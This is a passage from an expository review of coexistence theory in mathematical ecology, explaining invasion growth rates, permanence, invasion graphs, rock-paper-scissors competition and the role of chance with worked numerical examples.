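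Monotonicity excludes species in which a denser population can leave fewer individuals in the next generation than a sparser one. In the Ricker model, which fisheries biologists use, a density of N leaves N × e^(r − N) in the next generation. With r = 2, a density of 1 leaves 2.7, but a density of 4 leaves only 0.5. Chesson and Ellner accept that this restricts where their result applies. Ellner extended the result to such models in the same year by assuming instead that random variation can carry the two populations from any combination of densities to near any other.

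Chesson and Ellner also showed that a species with a negative invasion growth rate dies out with a probability as close to one as desired, provided it starts rare enough. Under further assumptions, mainly that bad years can always bring a species down to low density, extinction is certain from any starting densities. If only one rate is negative, that species dies out, and if both are negative, one of the two does. Under fixed conditions, founder control has an unstable balance point, but random variation normally knocks the populations off it. The exceptions are contrived. In one model that Chesson and Ellner constructed, both rates are negative, but if each species starts at a density of exactly one, both stay there forever because the weather has no effect at that point.

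In 2011 Schreiber knew of only one other set of theorems on persistence for several species in models of this kind, those in *Persistence in fluctuating environments* (Schreiber, Benaïm and Atchadé, 2010). That paper extends Hofbauer's weighted sum to random environments. All the species persist if one set of positive weights makes the weighted sum of their growth rates positive in every long-run state with a species missing. The theorem holds for any number of species and doesn't require monotonicity, but the populations must stay within fixed bounds.

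Their conclusion also differs slightly from stochastic boundedness. Chesson and Ellner's result is about the chance that a population is very low at a given date, as in a survey of a thousand similar meadows in the same year. Schreiber and colleagues' result is about the share of time, over thousands of years, that a single meadow has one of its species at very low numbers. Setting the threshold for "very low" low enough makes that share as small as one likes. Schreiber (2011), in *Persistence for stochastic difference equations*, treats the two as separate properties and conjectures that each theorem's conditions also guarantee the other's conclusion. Schreiber and colleagues also prove that, with enough random variation in the system, the populations settle into a single pattern of fluctuation regardless of where they start.

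The lottery model, which Chesson and Warner introduced in 1981, shows the theorem at work. Two species compete for territories, and every territory is always occupied. Each year a fraction d of the adults die, and the young take over the empty territories in proportion to how many each species has produced. When species 1 is rare, its yearly growth factor is

(1 − d) + d × (young per adult of species 1)/(young per adult of species 2)

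Suppose each species is equally likely to have the better year, and in its better year produces four times as many young per adult as the other. If a fifth of the adults die each year, the rare species multiplies by 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 in its good years and by 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 in its bad ones. Its invasion growth rate is the average of the logarithms of these two factors, +0.15 a year. By symmetry the other species has the same positive rate, so the two coexist. Without the fluctuations, they would compete equally for the same territories, and neither would have an advantage when rare.

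Schreiber finds that two competing species in the Ricker model coexist under the same conditions whether their growth varies randomly from year to year or stays constant at the same average. As in the Lotka–Volterra model, the invader's average growth rate depends on the resident only through the resident's average density, which the random variation leaves unchanged.

Later work relaxed the remaining assumptions. Roth and Schreiber allow good and bad years to come in runs and individuals to differ in age, size or location. *Stochastic Persistence* (2018) extends the average Lyapunov method to a broad class of random processes, including populations modeled in continuous time whose environment switches at random between a few states.

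### Errors in the equations and rates of exactly zero

Every model is an approximation, so a proof of coexistence is of little use if a slight change in the equations invalidates it. A community is robustly permanent if it is permanent and remains so under any sufficiently small change in its equations. Jansen and Sigmund warned in 1998 that arbitrarily small changes can make some permanent models lose permanence, but they conjectured that these cases are exceptional. By Hofbauer and Schreiber's theorem, two positive invasion growth rates are enough for robust permanence under the conditions given above. Schreiber and colleagues proved a similar result for random environments.

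These theorems guarantee some margin of error but don't give its size, which can be calculated for the running example. Suppose the true per-capita growth rates differ from the equations by up to 0.05 a year, above or below, and that the error can vary with density. Species 1 would then average between 90 and 110 individuals when alone. In the worst case, species 2 faces 110 of them, which lowers its invasion growth rate from 0.15 to 0.125, and the error in its own growth lowers it further to 0.075. The worst-case invasion growth rate for species 1 is 0.18. Both rates are still positive, so the species coexist. The margin is 0.10 a year, the error at which the worst-case rate for species 2 reaches zero.

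A rate of exactly zero leaves no margin for error, and it doesn't settle the outcome even if the equations are perfect. If a21 is 0.8, the 100 residents of species 1 take up exactly the 80 places that species 2 needs, so the invasion growth rate of species 2 is zero. The outcome then depends on how the few invaders affect the resident, which the invasion growth rate leaves out. If a12 is 0.6, each invader displaces 0.6 of a resident, which frees less room than the invader takes up, so species 2 slowly dies out. If a12 is 1.5, each invader displaces 1.5 residents, which frees more room than the invader takes up. Species 2 then grows, slowly at first, and eventually excludes species 1.

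A growth rate of zero is just as difficult to interpret in a random environment. Schreiber describes a result by Fagerholm and Högnäs for a single species in the Ricker model, whose growth rate varies randomly and averages exactly zero at low density. The population keeps returning to every range of densities, so it never dies out for good, but the average wait between returns is infinite, so it doesn't settle into a steady pattern either.

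### Numbers, time and extinction

The proof shows that both populations stay away from zero, but their minimum sizes may be very low. Jansen and Sigmund count this as a weakness that permanence shares with ordinary stability, since neither concept specifies how large a disturbance the community can withstand. The invasion growth rates don't indicate how large the populations will be either. If both carrying capacities in the running example were a hundred times smaller, both rates would stay the same, but the populations would settle at 0.74 and 0.43 of an individual.

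The population sizes also do not have to be constant, because stable coexistence does not require a stable equilibrium, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) stress. A permanent community always has an equilibrium with all its species present, but that equilibrium may be unstable.

Recovery can also take a long time. Species 2 invades at 0.15 a year, so it needs about fifteen years to increase tenfold from rarity. At 0.001 a year it would need about 2,300 years, and the theorem would still apply.

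The greatest gap comes from treating populations as densities that never reach zero. Real populations consist of whole individuals, and all of them may die without leaving offspring. This chance variation among individuals is called demographic stochasticity, and Schreiber notes that the models in his review leave it out. Proulx and Day (2001), in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity*, put finite populations into a lottery model and found that the geometric mean of the growth factors no longer always predicted the outcome. Högnäs (2013), in *On a stochastic Ricker competition model*, examined two finite populations that pass the test of mutual invasibility. Both are certain to die out eventually, because in every generation there is some chance that no individual leaves offspring. But the expected time until coexistence ends grows exponentially with the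 number of individuals the habitat can support.

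## When the test misjudges two competitors

The guarantee for two competitors assumes that each species grows from low numbers when alone and that the invader's growth rate has the same sign in every long-run state where the resident might settle. If either assumption fails, the test can predict coexistence for a pair that later loses one or both species, or rule out coexistence for a pair that could live together indefinitely.

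### Species that need numbers

An Allee effect occurs when per-capita growth falls at low numbers, for example because mates or cooperators are scarce. If the effect is strong enough, a population grows only above some threshold and dies out below it. Such a species can persist for centuries at high numbers even though it cannot increase from rarity. Johnson and Hastings use this as their simplest case of persistence that an invasion test would miss.

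Gil, Baskett and Schreiber (2019), in *Social information drives ecological outcomes among competing species*, model animals that compete for resources but also help each other avoid predators. An alarm call warns every animal nearby, and so does the sight of a neighbour fleeing. The number of predators is fixed. In the notation of the Lotka–Volterra model, the per-capita growth rate of species 1 is

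r(1 − (N1 + a N2)/K) − p/(1 + b N1 + c N2)

Here p is the death rate from predators for an animal with no neighbours to warn it. The constant b measures how much protection the animal gets from each member of its own species, and c measures how much it gets from each member of the other species. The two species are identical, so the rate for species 2 is the same with N1 and N2 swapped.

Suppose r = 0.5 and p = 0.6 per year, K = 100 and b = 0.04. A few animals on their own decline by 0.1 a year because predators kill them faster than they can breed. But 68 animals warn each other well enough to reduce deaths from predators to 0.16 a year, and at that size the population holds steady. Above about 7 animals it grows towards 68, and below 7 it dies out. Gil and colleagues show that when bK is above 1, a population can persist in this way as long as p stays below

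(r/4)(√(bK) + 1/√(bK))²

which is 0.78 here.

We now add the second species, with a = 0.5 and c = 0.04. When 68 residents are present, competition lowers the invader's growth rate from 0.5 to 0.33 a year, and predation lowers it by another 0.16, to 0.17, so the invader increases. The same holds with the roles swapped. The pair passes the test, and the two populations settle at about 51 each. But if a harsh winter leaves only three of each species, there are too few animals to give warning and both species die out, whereas both recover if four of each remain.

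The test wrongly predicts permanence here because it covers only cases where one species is rare and benefits from the common species' warnings. Hofbauer's weighted sum reveals the problem because it is also evaluated in the empty habitat, where both species have a growth rate of −0.1 and no positive weights can make the sum positive.

The same model can produce the opposite error. In the table, the total protection, b + c, stays at 0.08, and only the amount from each species changes. When the two species are equally numerous, only the total matters, so every version has the same joint state.

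| Protection from own species (b) | Protection from the other species (c) | Population of each species alone | Invasion growth rate of each species | Stable joint state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 68 | 0.17 | 51 of each |
| 0.005 | 0.075 | Dies out | No resident to invade | 51 of each |
| 0.075 | 0.005 | 83 | −0.13 | 51 of each |

When most of the protection comes from the other species, neither can live alone, and Gil and colleagues call such competitors obligate mutualists. Neither species can form a resident population for the other to invade, and a few animals released into the empty habitat die out. But 51 of each species can live together and recover from moderate losses, so an ecologist relying on growth from rarity would wrongly conclude that the two cannot coexist.

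### Joint states that rare species cannot reach

When most of the protection comes from an animal's own species, each species can live alone but neither can invade the other. In the Lotka–Volterra model, two negative invasion growth rates mean founder control, and the joint state is unstable. In this case the joint state is stable, but a species that starts out rare cannot reach it. If one species numbers 74, the other recovers when it starts with 20 individuals but dies out when it starts with 10.

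Whether the two species coexist then depends on how often disturbances push one of them below its threshold. Schreiber, Yamamichi and Strauss (2019) studied this for positive frequency dependence, in which an individual does better when its own species makes up a larger share of the community. This may happen when two plants share pollinators, because the rarer plant receives mostly the other species' pollen and sets less seed.

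Let x be a species' share of all the plants. Pollination multiplies its seed output by x/(x + 0.1(1 − x)), which rises with x. Competition multiplies it by 1/(x + 0.2(1 − x)), which falls with x because plants of the other species compete with it only a fifth as strongly as its own do. At a share of 10 per cent, the weaker competition matters more, and the rare species leaves 1.75 times as many seeds per plant as the common one. At 1 per cent, the lack of pollen matters more, and it leaves 0.44 times as many. A rare species declines if its share is below a threshold of just under 3 per cent, so both species fail the invasion test. But a community that starts near equal shares stays there if conditions are constant.

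Weather that affects both species equally leaves their shares unchanged, so it doesn't threaten this community. But if a bad year cuts the seed output of only one species to a quarter, four such years in a row reduce that species from half of the community to 1.5 per cent, and it then keeps declining even in normal years. If bad years occur at random, such a run will eventually happen. The test is therefore wrong about this pair under constant conditions, but right in the long run if the weather harms the two species at different times.

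### Residents with more than one long-run state

An invasion growth rate describes how an invader grows when the resident is in one particular long-run state. If the resident has several such states, there may be several rates, and Johnson and Hastings treat the rate as undefined in that case. Even the sign of the rate can differ between states, as it does for McGehee and Armstrong's predators, a case that the third condition of the guarantee is meant to exclude.

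*Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (McGehee and Armstrong, 1977) considers predators that affect each other only through the prey they eat. If their growth rates rise linearly with the amount of prey R, two predators cannot coexist on one prey species. Suppose the predators have population sizes N1 and N2 and growth rates e1 R − m1 and e2 R − m2. The quantity e2 ln N1 − e1 ln N2 then changes at the rate e1 m2 − e2 m1. This rate does not depend on R, so unless it is zero, the quantity drifts steadily in one direction however the prey fluctuates, and one predator is lost. If the rate is zero, the quantity never changes, and no joint state can draw the populations back after a disturbance.

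Most predators can eat only so much, so their growth levels off when prey is abundant. By allowing growth to be nonlinear, McGehee and Armstrong constructed a community in which two predators persist on one prey species through population cycles.

A simplified example shows why the cycle matters. Predator 1 gains R/(1 + R) from prey and dies at a rate of 0.5, so it breaks even at R = 1. Predator 2 gains 0.1R and dies at a rate of 0.15, so it breaks even at R = 1.5. When predator 1 and its prey are at equilibrium, R is 1 and predator 2 declines at a rate of 0.05.

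Suppose this equilibrium is unstable, and the prey instead spends half its time at 0.25 and half at 4. Predator 1 then gains 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Its average gain is still 0.5, so it remains a resident with zero average growth. But the average amount of prey has risen from 1 to 2.125, because predator 1 makes poor use of prey when it is abundant. Predator 2 makes full use of it, so its invasion growth rate is 0.2125 − 0.15, or about +0.06. When predator 2 is the resident and holds the prey at 1.5, predator 1 gains 0.6 and has an invasion growth rate of 0.10.

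An ecologist who solved only for the equilibrium would conclude that predator 1 excludes predator 2. The invasion growth rate in the cycle gives the better answer, because the equilibrium is unstable and the slightest disturbance moves the populations away from it and towards the cycle. Strictly speaking, the community still isn't permanent, because a single curve of starting points with all three species present leads to the equilibrium and the loss of predator 2. Almost no real community would start exactly on that curve or stay on it.

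Choosing which invasion growth rate to use is harder when the resident has two stable states, such as a high and a low population size, and the invader can increase in only one of them. Each rate is correct for its own state, and the outcome depends on the resident's history, which determines the state it is in.

### The resident strikes back

An invader can also push the resident from one long-run state to another. In *The resident strikes back*, Mylius and Diekmann (2001) describe a species that invades successfully, shifts the resident's cycle and then dies out because of the shift. Both competitors breed once and die, as Pacific salmon do, the resident at one year old and the invader at two.

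Diekmann (2004), in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, explains the mechanism with a model in which the newborns of both species crowd each other in a shared nursery. A fraction e^(−I) of newborns survives the first year, where I is the density of newborns. Suppose each surviving annual leaves 10 newborns the next year, and each biennial that survives the nursery leaves an average of 6 the year after that, allowing for deaths in between. Under constant nursery conditions, the annual would exclude the biennial.

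With only annuals present, the density of newborns alternates between 0.93 and 3.67. After a year with few newborns, many survive to breed, so the nursery is crowded the next year. Few survive the crowding, so the year after that is sparse again.

Biennials reproduce two years after birth, so a family's newborns all use the nursery in sparse years or all use it in crowded years. In sparse years 39 per cent of newborns survive, and each biennial newborn leaves 6 × 0.39, or about 2.4, newborns two years later. A family that uses the nursery in these years therefore has an invasion growth rate of (ln 2.4)/2, or about 0.43 a year. A family that uses it in crowded years has a rate of −0.94.

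Biennials introduced at a density of 0.001 in the sparse years increase at first, and they crowd the annuals' young in those years. Fewer annuals survive to breed, so the next year's nursery is less crowded. More young survive there, which makes the sparse years more crowded. After 16 years the biennials have reached a density of 0.30, and the difference between sparse and crowded years has nearly disappeared. The annuals' cycle then builds up again in the opposite phase, so the biennials' young are born into the crowded years. By year 26 the biennials are back below 0.001 and still declining.

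The annuals can also invade an established population of these biennials, at 1.4 a year, so each species passes the test, yet one still dies out. A high invasion growth rate therefore does not guarantee that a species persists. If the biennials leave 3 newborns instead of 6, they invade at 0.08 a year, but they disturb the annuals' cycle too little to reverse it. Both species then persist, with the biennials at a density of about 0.05 in the sparse years. Diekmann found the same sequence, in which a biennial that becomes a stronger competitor first coexists with the annual and then causes its own expulsion.

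Mylius and Diekmann call the resident's strategy "invasible, yet invincible". The resident's victory may not last, because once the cycle has reversed, the other family of biennials gets the sparse years and can then invade. An inferior competitor may therefore keep reappearing for a while.

Geritz and colleagues (2002), in *Invasion dynamics and attractor inheritance*, show that most such reversals are ruled out when the invader is similar enough to the resident, because the combined population then stays close to the resident's original long-run state throughout the invasion. Exceptions arise mainly near points where a slight change in the resident's traits would cause an abrupt shift in its long-run state.

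This condition is most useful for evolution by small steps, where the invader is a mutant of the resident. An annual and a biennial aren't similar enough for it to apply, and many pairs of separate species won't be either. For those pairs, an ecologist has to follow the model beyond the early stage of the invasion.

### Whether the test is necessary, sufficient or neither

Two recent reviews disagree about what these failures mean. Clark and colleagues call mutual invasibility "necessary, but not sufficient" for coexistence, meaning that competitors cannot coexist without it but that it does not guarantee they will. Johnson and Hastings call it neither necessary nor sufficient.

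Much of the disagreement arises because the reviews define coexistence differently. Clark and colleagues make their claim about permanence. An Allee effect that prevents growth from rarity rules out permanence, so a species that persists only at high numbers isn't an exception to their claim. Johnson and Hastings use a looser definition, that interacting species occur together for a long time. They consider permanence too strict because it requires recovery from arbitrarily large disturbances. By their definition, two obligate mutualists that have lived together for centuries coexist, although they could not recover if both became rare.

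| Case | Passes the test? | Permanent? | Stable joint state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual warning, equal protection from both species | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutual warning, most protection from own species | No | No | Yes |
| Annual and strong biennial | Yes | No | No |

The animals that rely mainly on their own species' warnings fail the test but have a stable joint state. They show that passing the test isn't necessary for coexistence if a stable joint state counts as coexistence, but not if coexistence means permanence. For two competitors that can each live alone, a negative invasion growth rate rules out permanence, because a community that starts close enough to the resident's long-run state can lose the invader. The test fails to settle whether they are permanent only when a rate is exactly zero.

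The claim that mutual invasibility is necessary needs a qualification, even for permanence. A predator and its only prey can form a permanent community, but the predator cannot live alone, so there is no resident population for the prey to invade. Spaak and Schreiber give this as a typical case in which ecologists cannot do the test as usually stated.

Changing the definition of coexistence doesn't make the test sufficient. The annual and the strong biennial both have positive invasion growth rates, yet they have neither permanence nor a stable joint state. The two reviews agree on this but emphasise different problems. Clark and colleagues focus mainly on communities of many species, where the residents may not coexist without the invader and rock-paper-scissors competition can occur. Johnson and Hastings also cite the resident that strikes back, which can occur with only two competitors.

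Johnson and Hastings do accept the test as sufficient for two species whose per-capita growth rates fall as population sizes rise. The Lotka–Volterra competitors meet this condition, but the animals that warn each other don't, because at low numbers each additional animal raises the growth rate of the others. Johnson and Hastings also defend the test as a rule of thumb, partly because they think the common alternatives are worse. For instance, checking for recovery from tiny disturbances around an equilibrium would miss McGehee and Armstrong's two predators, which persist only by cycling.

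## What replaces the test when there are more than two species

The obvious way to extend mutual invasibility is to remove each species in turn, let the others settle, and check whether the missing species can invade. As Johnson and Hastings state the criterion, each species in a community of S species must have a positive invasion growth rate when the other S − 1 are the residents.

This check is sometimes enough. Suppose three competitors each have an intrinsic growth rate and a carrying capacity of 1, and every competition coefficient is 0.3. Any two settle at 0.77 each, so the third has an invasion growth rate of 1 − 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.54, and all three coexist. Spaak and Schreiber accept the check for competitors like these, where every pair interacts about equally strongly. They call it the "naive invasion criterion" when it is applied more widely.

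A species' invasion growth rate is undefined when the others can't persist without it, as when a predator loses its only prey. Spaak and Schreiber consider this the most frequent obstacle in practice. In an earlier study of 33 communities with measured competition coefficients, a team led by Spaak could not analyse many of the communities for this reason.

The invasion growth rates can also all exist and be positive in a community that isn't permanent, for example because of an Allee effect. When only some of the species can coexist, the criterion doesn't show which ones can or why the rest fail to invade.

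### Rock-paper-scissors competition

In 1975 Robert May and Warren Leonard described three competitors that behave like the moves in the children's game. Paper excludes rock, scissors exclude paper, and rock excludes scissors. Each has an intrinsic growth rate and a carrying capacity of 1. The competition coefficient is β for the effect of a winner on the species it excludes, and α for the effect of the loser on the winner, with α below 1 and β above 1. If R, P and S are the densities of rock, paper and scissors, the equations are

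dR/dt = R(1 − R − βP − αS)

dP/dt = P(1 − P − βS − αR)

dS/dt = S(1 − S − βR − αP)

When rock is the resident, R is 1 and the other two are close to zero. Paper then grows at 1 − α, and scissors decline at β − 1. The same two rates apply when paper or scissors is the resident.

The naive criterion can't be used here because one species in every pair excludes the other, so no pair persists for the third species to invade. The only subcommunities are the empty habitat and each species alone. At least one missing species can invade each of these, but that isn't enough to determine whether all three coexist.

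Suppose rock has just displaced scissors. Scissors decline at rate β − 1 while rock dominates. Once paper has replaced rock, scissors grow at rate 1 − α, and they must regain everything they lost before they can replace paper. Paper's turn therefore lasts about (β − 1)/(1 − α) times as long as rock's, and the same ratio holds between each later turn and the one before it.

With α = 0.5 and β = 1.3, the ratio is 0.6, so the turns get shorter and the lows become less severe. If one species falls to 1 per cent of its carrying capacity, the next falls only to about 6 per cent. If β is 1.8 instead, the ratio is 1.6. After a low of 1 per cent, the next species falls to 0.06 per cent and the one after that to less than 0.001 per cent.

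| α | β | Growth of the invader | Growth of the other rare species | α + β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.8 | Permanent |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 2.3 | Not permanent |

The dividing line is α + β = 2, where growth and decline balance. Hofbauer's weighted sum gives the same condition. With equal weights, the growth rates when any one species is alone sum to 2 − α − β, which is +0.2 in the first row and −0.3 in the second. The rates have the same signs in both rows, so no test that uses only signs could distinguish these communities.

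### Drawing an invasion graph

Hofbauer and Schreiber investigated when the signs of the invasion growth rates are enough to determine whether species coexist. Their method uses an invasion graph, a diagram of all the subcommunities with arrows showing how invasions can change one into another. They illustrate how to draw it with a model of two competing prey and a predator.

Suppose prey A and prey B each have an intrinsic growth rate of 0.5 and a carrying capacity of 1. They compete with a coefficient of 1.5, so without the predator the outcome is founder control. The predator switches to whichever prey is more common. It dies at a rate of 0.1 without food, and its growth rate rises by 0.3 for each unit of density of the prey it is hunting.

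The first step is to list the subcommunities, including the empty habitat. In a Lotka–Volterra model, this means solving a set of linear equations for each combination of species and discarding any solution with a negative population. The predator can't live alone, so it appears only together with prey.

The second step is to calculate the invasion growth rate of every missing species in each subcommunity. When A is alone at a density of 1, all the predators hunt A, so a rare predator grows at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. When A and B are both present, each settles at a density of 0.4 and half the predators hunt each prey, so a rare predator grows at only 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.02. When A lives with the predator, predation holds A at 0.33 and no predators hunt B while it is rare, so B grows at 0.5 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.33) = 0.25.

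| Subcommunity | Rate of A | Rate of B | Rate of predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty habitat | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| A alone | Resident | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| B alone | −0.25 | Resident | 0.2 |
| A and B | Resident | Resident | 0.02 |
| A and predator | Resident | 0.25 | Resident |
| B and predator | 0.25 | Resident | Resident |

The third step is to draw the arrows. An arrow runs from one subcommunity to another if every species gained can invade the first and no species lost can invade the second. For example, an arrow runs from A alone to A with the predator, because the predator can invade and no species is lost. Another runs from A and B together to A alone, because B is lost and can't invade A alone. No arrow runs from A with the predator to B with the predator, because A is lost but can invade B with the predator.

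An arrow can stand for the arrival of several species at once, as in the arrow from the empty habitat to A and B together. Earlier diagrams often included only single arrivals, and Hofbauer and Schreiber warn that such diagrams can miss cycles caused by joint invasions. An arrow can also involve a species that is in neither of the subcommunities it connects. Spaak and Schreiber give an example in which a predator invades three competitors and weakens two of them until the third excludes them. The predator then starves, so the arrow runs from the three competitors to the one survivor.

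The last step is to look for cycles, which are routes along the arrows that return to their starting point. This example has none, because every route ends at either A with the predator or B with the predator.

### The theorem for graphs without cycles

If the graph has no cycles, the community is robustly permanent as long as each subcommunity can be invaded by at least one species missing from it. Every row of the table contains a positive rate, so the two prey and the predator coexist, although the prey can't coexist stably without the predator. Hofbauer and Schreiber cite earlier work showing that predators that don't switch between prey can't make prey under founder control coexist.

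As with two competitors, the populations must stay bounded, and a missing species' invasion growth rate must be nonzero and have the same sign in every long-run state of a given subcommunity. In Lotka–Volterra models, the sign is the same whenever each combination of species has at most one equilibrium, because the average densities then equal the equilibrium densities even if the populations fluctuate.

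A community that stays close to extinction can move from one subcommunity to another only along the arrows. If the arrows form no cycles, the community must eventually stay near a single subcommunity, where a missing species that can invade will increase and move the community away from extinction. If they form a cycle, the community can keep going around it and come closer to extinction on every round, as happens in the rock-paper-scissors model when α + β is above 2.

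Two competitors can't form such a cycle, because an arrow from species 1 alone to species 2 alone requires that species 2 can invade species 1, and the reverse arrow requires that it can't. This is why the signs of the invasion growth rates are enough for two competitors that meet the conditions.

The theorem also has a converse, as the test for two competitors does. A community isn't permanent if it has a subcommunity in which every missing species has a negative invasion growth rate.

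Hofbauer and Schreiber also found a shortcut for graphs without cycles. To test whether a species is safe from extinction, it is enough to check that its invasion growth rate is positive in each subcommunity that lacks it and cannot be invaded by any other missing species. Subcommunities that another missing species can invade already meet the theorem's condition.

In one example with five competitors, only one subcommunity has to be checked for each species. For species 1, it consists of species 2, 3 and 4, without species 5. When species 1 invades, it displaces species 3 and 4, leaving only species 1 and 2. Species 5, 3 and 4 can then invade in that order, until all five are present. An invasion can therefore temporarily reduce the number of species even when the full community is permanent.

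In a second example with five competitors, two different three-species sets are end states, meaning permanent subcommunities that no missing species can invade. Which one forms depends on the starting populations.

The method also works for models that require simulation. Hofbauer and Schreiber applied it to three microbes that compete for one nutrient in a chemostat whose dilution rate rises and falls around a mean of 0.4675. With a constant rate, the species with the lowest R* would exclude the others. All three coexist when the rate varies by 0.3 either way, but species 3 is lost when it varies by 0.325, and species 2 when it varies by 0.275. Schreiber has since extended the theorem to communities subject to sudden events such as floods.

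### Thousands of rates and a community of six plants

The number of invasion growth rates to calculate grows quickly with the number of species. Each subcommunity has a rate for every species it lacks, so n species have up to n × 2^(n−1) rates. That is 12 for three species and, as Spaak and Schreiber point out, 5,120 for ten. Twenty species could have more than ten million. The actual number is lower if some combinations of species can't persist.

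Spaak and Schreiber propose using the whole graph to decide which species coexist, and then at most one rate per species to explain why. For each species in the end state, they examine its growth rate when it invades all the others in that state, provided the others can persist without it. For each excluded species, they examine its negative growth rate when it invades the end state.

They applied this to a Lotka–Volterra model of six competing plants, based on data from Geijzendorffer and colleagues. The graph has no cycles and a single end state, which contains every species except species 3. Spaak's earlier study had not analysed this end state, because when one of its five species is removed, the other four can persist together only if the removed species is 1, 2 or 5.

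Tests of pairs would have been a poor guide to this community. Species 4, 5 and 6 all persist in it, yet species 6 excludes species 5 when only those two are present, and species 4 excludes species 6 in the same way. The graph shows that species 5 can't invade a community of species 1, 2 and 6, but can once species 4 has joined them. Species 4 therefore helps species 5 indirectly, and without it the other four species could not persist together. Spaak and Schreiber conjecture that whenever removing a species leaves a set that can't persist together, the removed species was indirectly helping one of the others.

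Species 3 fails because its niche overlaps too much with those of the residents; its competitive ability isn't unusually low. These conclusions depend on the measured coefficients, and an error large enough to change the sign of an invasion growth rate could change the arrows and the end state.

### When the graph has a cycle

A community can coexist even if its graph contains a cycle. The rock-paper-scissors graph has a cycle at both values of β, and the community is permanent at the lower value. A graph with a cycle can also leave out important changes. Even when the three species coexist, no arrow can represent the move from one species to all three, so the graph only partly shows how the community forms.

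For a simple cycle, where only one missing species can invade at each stage, ecologists can compare growth with decline around the whole cycle, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Hofbauer and Schreiber know of no general method for more complicated cycles, and researchers still study many of them individually. *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities* (2026) identified three attracting cycles by simulation and checked when each was stable by following trajectories from one stage to the next.

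Another approach is to find conditions that rule out cycles in advance. Spaak and Schreiber called identifying the food webs that never produce cycles an important open problem. Bortolan, Kalita and colleagues give a partial answer in their preprint *Preventing cycles in Lotka–Volterra systems* (2026). They prove that cycles cannot occur, whatever the intrinsic growth rates, if each species limits itself more strongly than all the other species together affect it. The effects of other species can be harmful or beneficial, and a weighted version of the condition covers more communities.

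Their proof uses a weighted sum of the missing species' growth rates, which Hofbauer also used to prove permanence. Under their condition, the sum falls along every arrow, so no route can return to its start. In this section's first example, with every coefficient at 0.3, the sum is 3 in the empty habitat, 1.4 with one resident and 0.54 with two. In the rock-paper-scissors model, the sum is the same for each species alone, so it doesn't rule out a cycle.

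The condition is sufficient for coexistence but not necessary. Bortolan and colleagues consider the rock-paper-scissors model with α = 0, where their condition holds only if β is below 1. When β is above 1, the invasion graph contains a cycle, but the species still coexist until β reaches 2.

The result is also of limited use for testing permanence. A community that meets the condition already approaches the same end state from any start with all species present, so an ecologist could test for permanence by solving for that state. The new result guarantees that, as the community forms, successive invasions eventually stop, however many species arrive at once and in whatever order.

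Bortolan and colleagues also show that cycles need some asymmetry in how species affect one another. For communities with sufficiently strong self-limitation, they calculate a threshold of asymmetry below which no cycle can occur. But this threshold roughly halves with each added species, so it is of little use for large communities.

*A five-species counterexample to the Hofbauer–Kon–Saito conjecture on qualitative permanence* (Beldiman and Halanay, 2026) shows that cycles can prevent coexistence even without rock-paper-scissors competition. Hofbauer, Kon and Saito conjectured in 2008 that certain patterns of help and harm, none of which includes direct competition or mutualism between two species, guarantee permanence at any strength of interaction if a joint equilibrium exists. They proved this for up to three species.

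In the counterexample, species 1 eats species 2 and 3 and can also live without them. Species 4 helps species 2, species 2 helps species 5, and species 5 harms species 4. The community has a joint equilibrium, and some missing species can invade every subcommunity, yet it can still follow this cycle:

| Residents | Invader and its growth rate | Growth rates of other missing species | Next residents |
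|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Species 4, 1.0 | Species 2, −1.7; species 5, −2.0 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | Species 2, 10.3 | Species 5, −2.0 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Species 5, 37.0 | Species 3, −1.25 | 1, 2 and 5 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | Species 3, 1.75 | Species 4, −23.0 | 1 and 3 |

Species 4 declines at a rate of 23 while species 1, 2 and 5 are the residents, and later recovers at a rate of only 1. Beldiman and Halanay combine growth and decline over the whole cycle into a single ratio, which is 1.03 here. Because the ratio is above 1, communities that start near the cycle approach it, and the missing species become rarer on each round. Beldiman and Halanay also give examples with larger ratios, so the result doesn't depend on this narrow margin.

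To see how often this happens, they kept the interaction coefficients fixed and sampled 4,000 sets of intrinsic growth rates that allow a joint equilibrium. In 82.1 per cent, the graph had no cycles, so the theorem guaranteed permanence. Another 8.2 per cent had an attracting cycle, and for the other 9.7 per cent their test was inconclusive. The coefficients come from a community built to produce a cycle, so these percentages aren't estimates for natural communities.

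Beldiman and Halanay also announce that the conjecture holds for four species, which would make five the smallest number at which it fails. Their computer-assisted proof is to appear in a separate paper.

According to Spaak and Schreiber, ecologists rarely observe endless cycling in real communities. It might be hard to recognise, because the community spends longer and longer near each set of residents and looks stable until the next invader becomes common. A real cycle also could not continue indefinitely. Beldiman and Halanay expect chance to eliminate one of the species after a few rounds, once it is down to a few individuals.

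## What a positive rate means for small populations

Most invasions start with only a few individuals, such as a single seed or a pair of birds, so chance can end them even when the invasion growth rate is positive. The rate leaves out this risk because it is calculated as if there were enough invaders for chance births and deaths to average out.

A birth-death process shows how large the risk is. Suppose each individual gives birth at rate b and dies at rate d, whatever happens to the others, so the per-capita growth rate is b − d. Let q be the chance that one individual's line eventually dies out. Either the individual dies before it breeds, with probability d/(b + d), or it gives birth, with probability b/(b + d). After a birth there are two individuals, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability q². Therefore

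q = d/(b + d) + (b/(b + d)) × q²

The solutions are 1 and d/b. If b is larger than d, the line dies out with probability d/b and survives with probability 1 − d/b. Otherwise, it is certain to die out.

With a birth rate of 1.1 and a death rate of 1.0 a year, the line descended from a single invader survives with a probability of 9 per cent. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability is 33 per cent. Both populations grow at 0.1 a year, but the first has many more births and deaths for the same growth, which gives a small family more chances to die out.

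Larger founding groups are more likely to establish. If n individuals arrive together, all of their lines die out with probability (d/b)^n, where b and d are the per-capita birth and death rates. A 95 per cent chance of establishment requires 32 founders at the faster turnover rate and 8 at the slower one.

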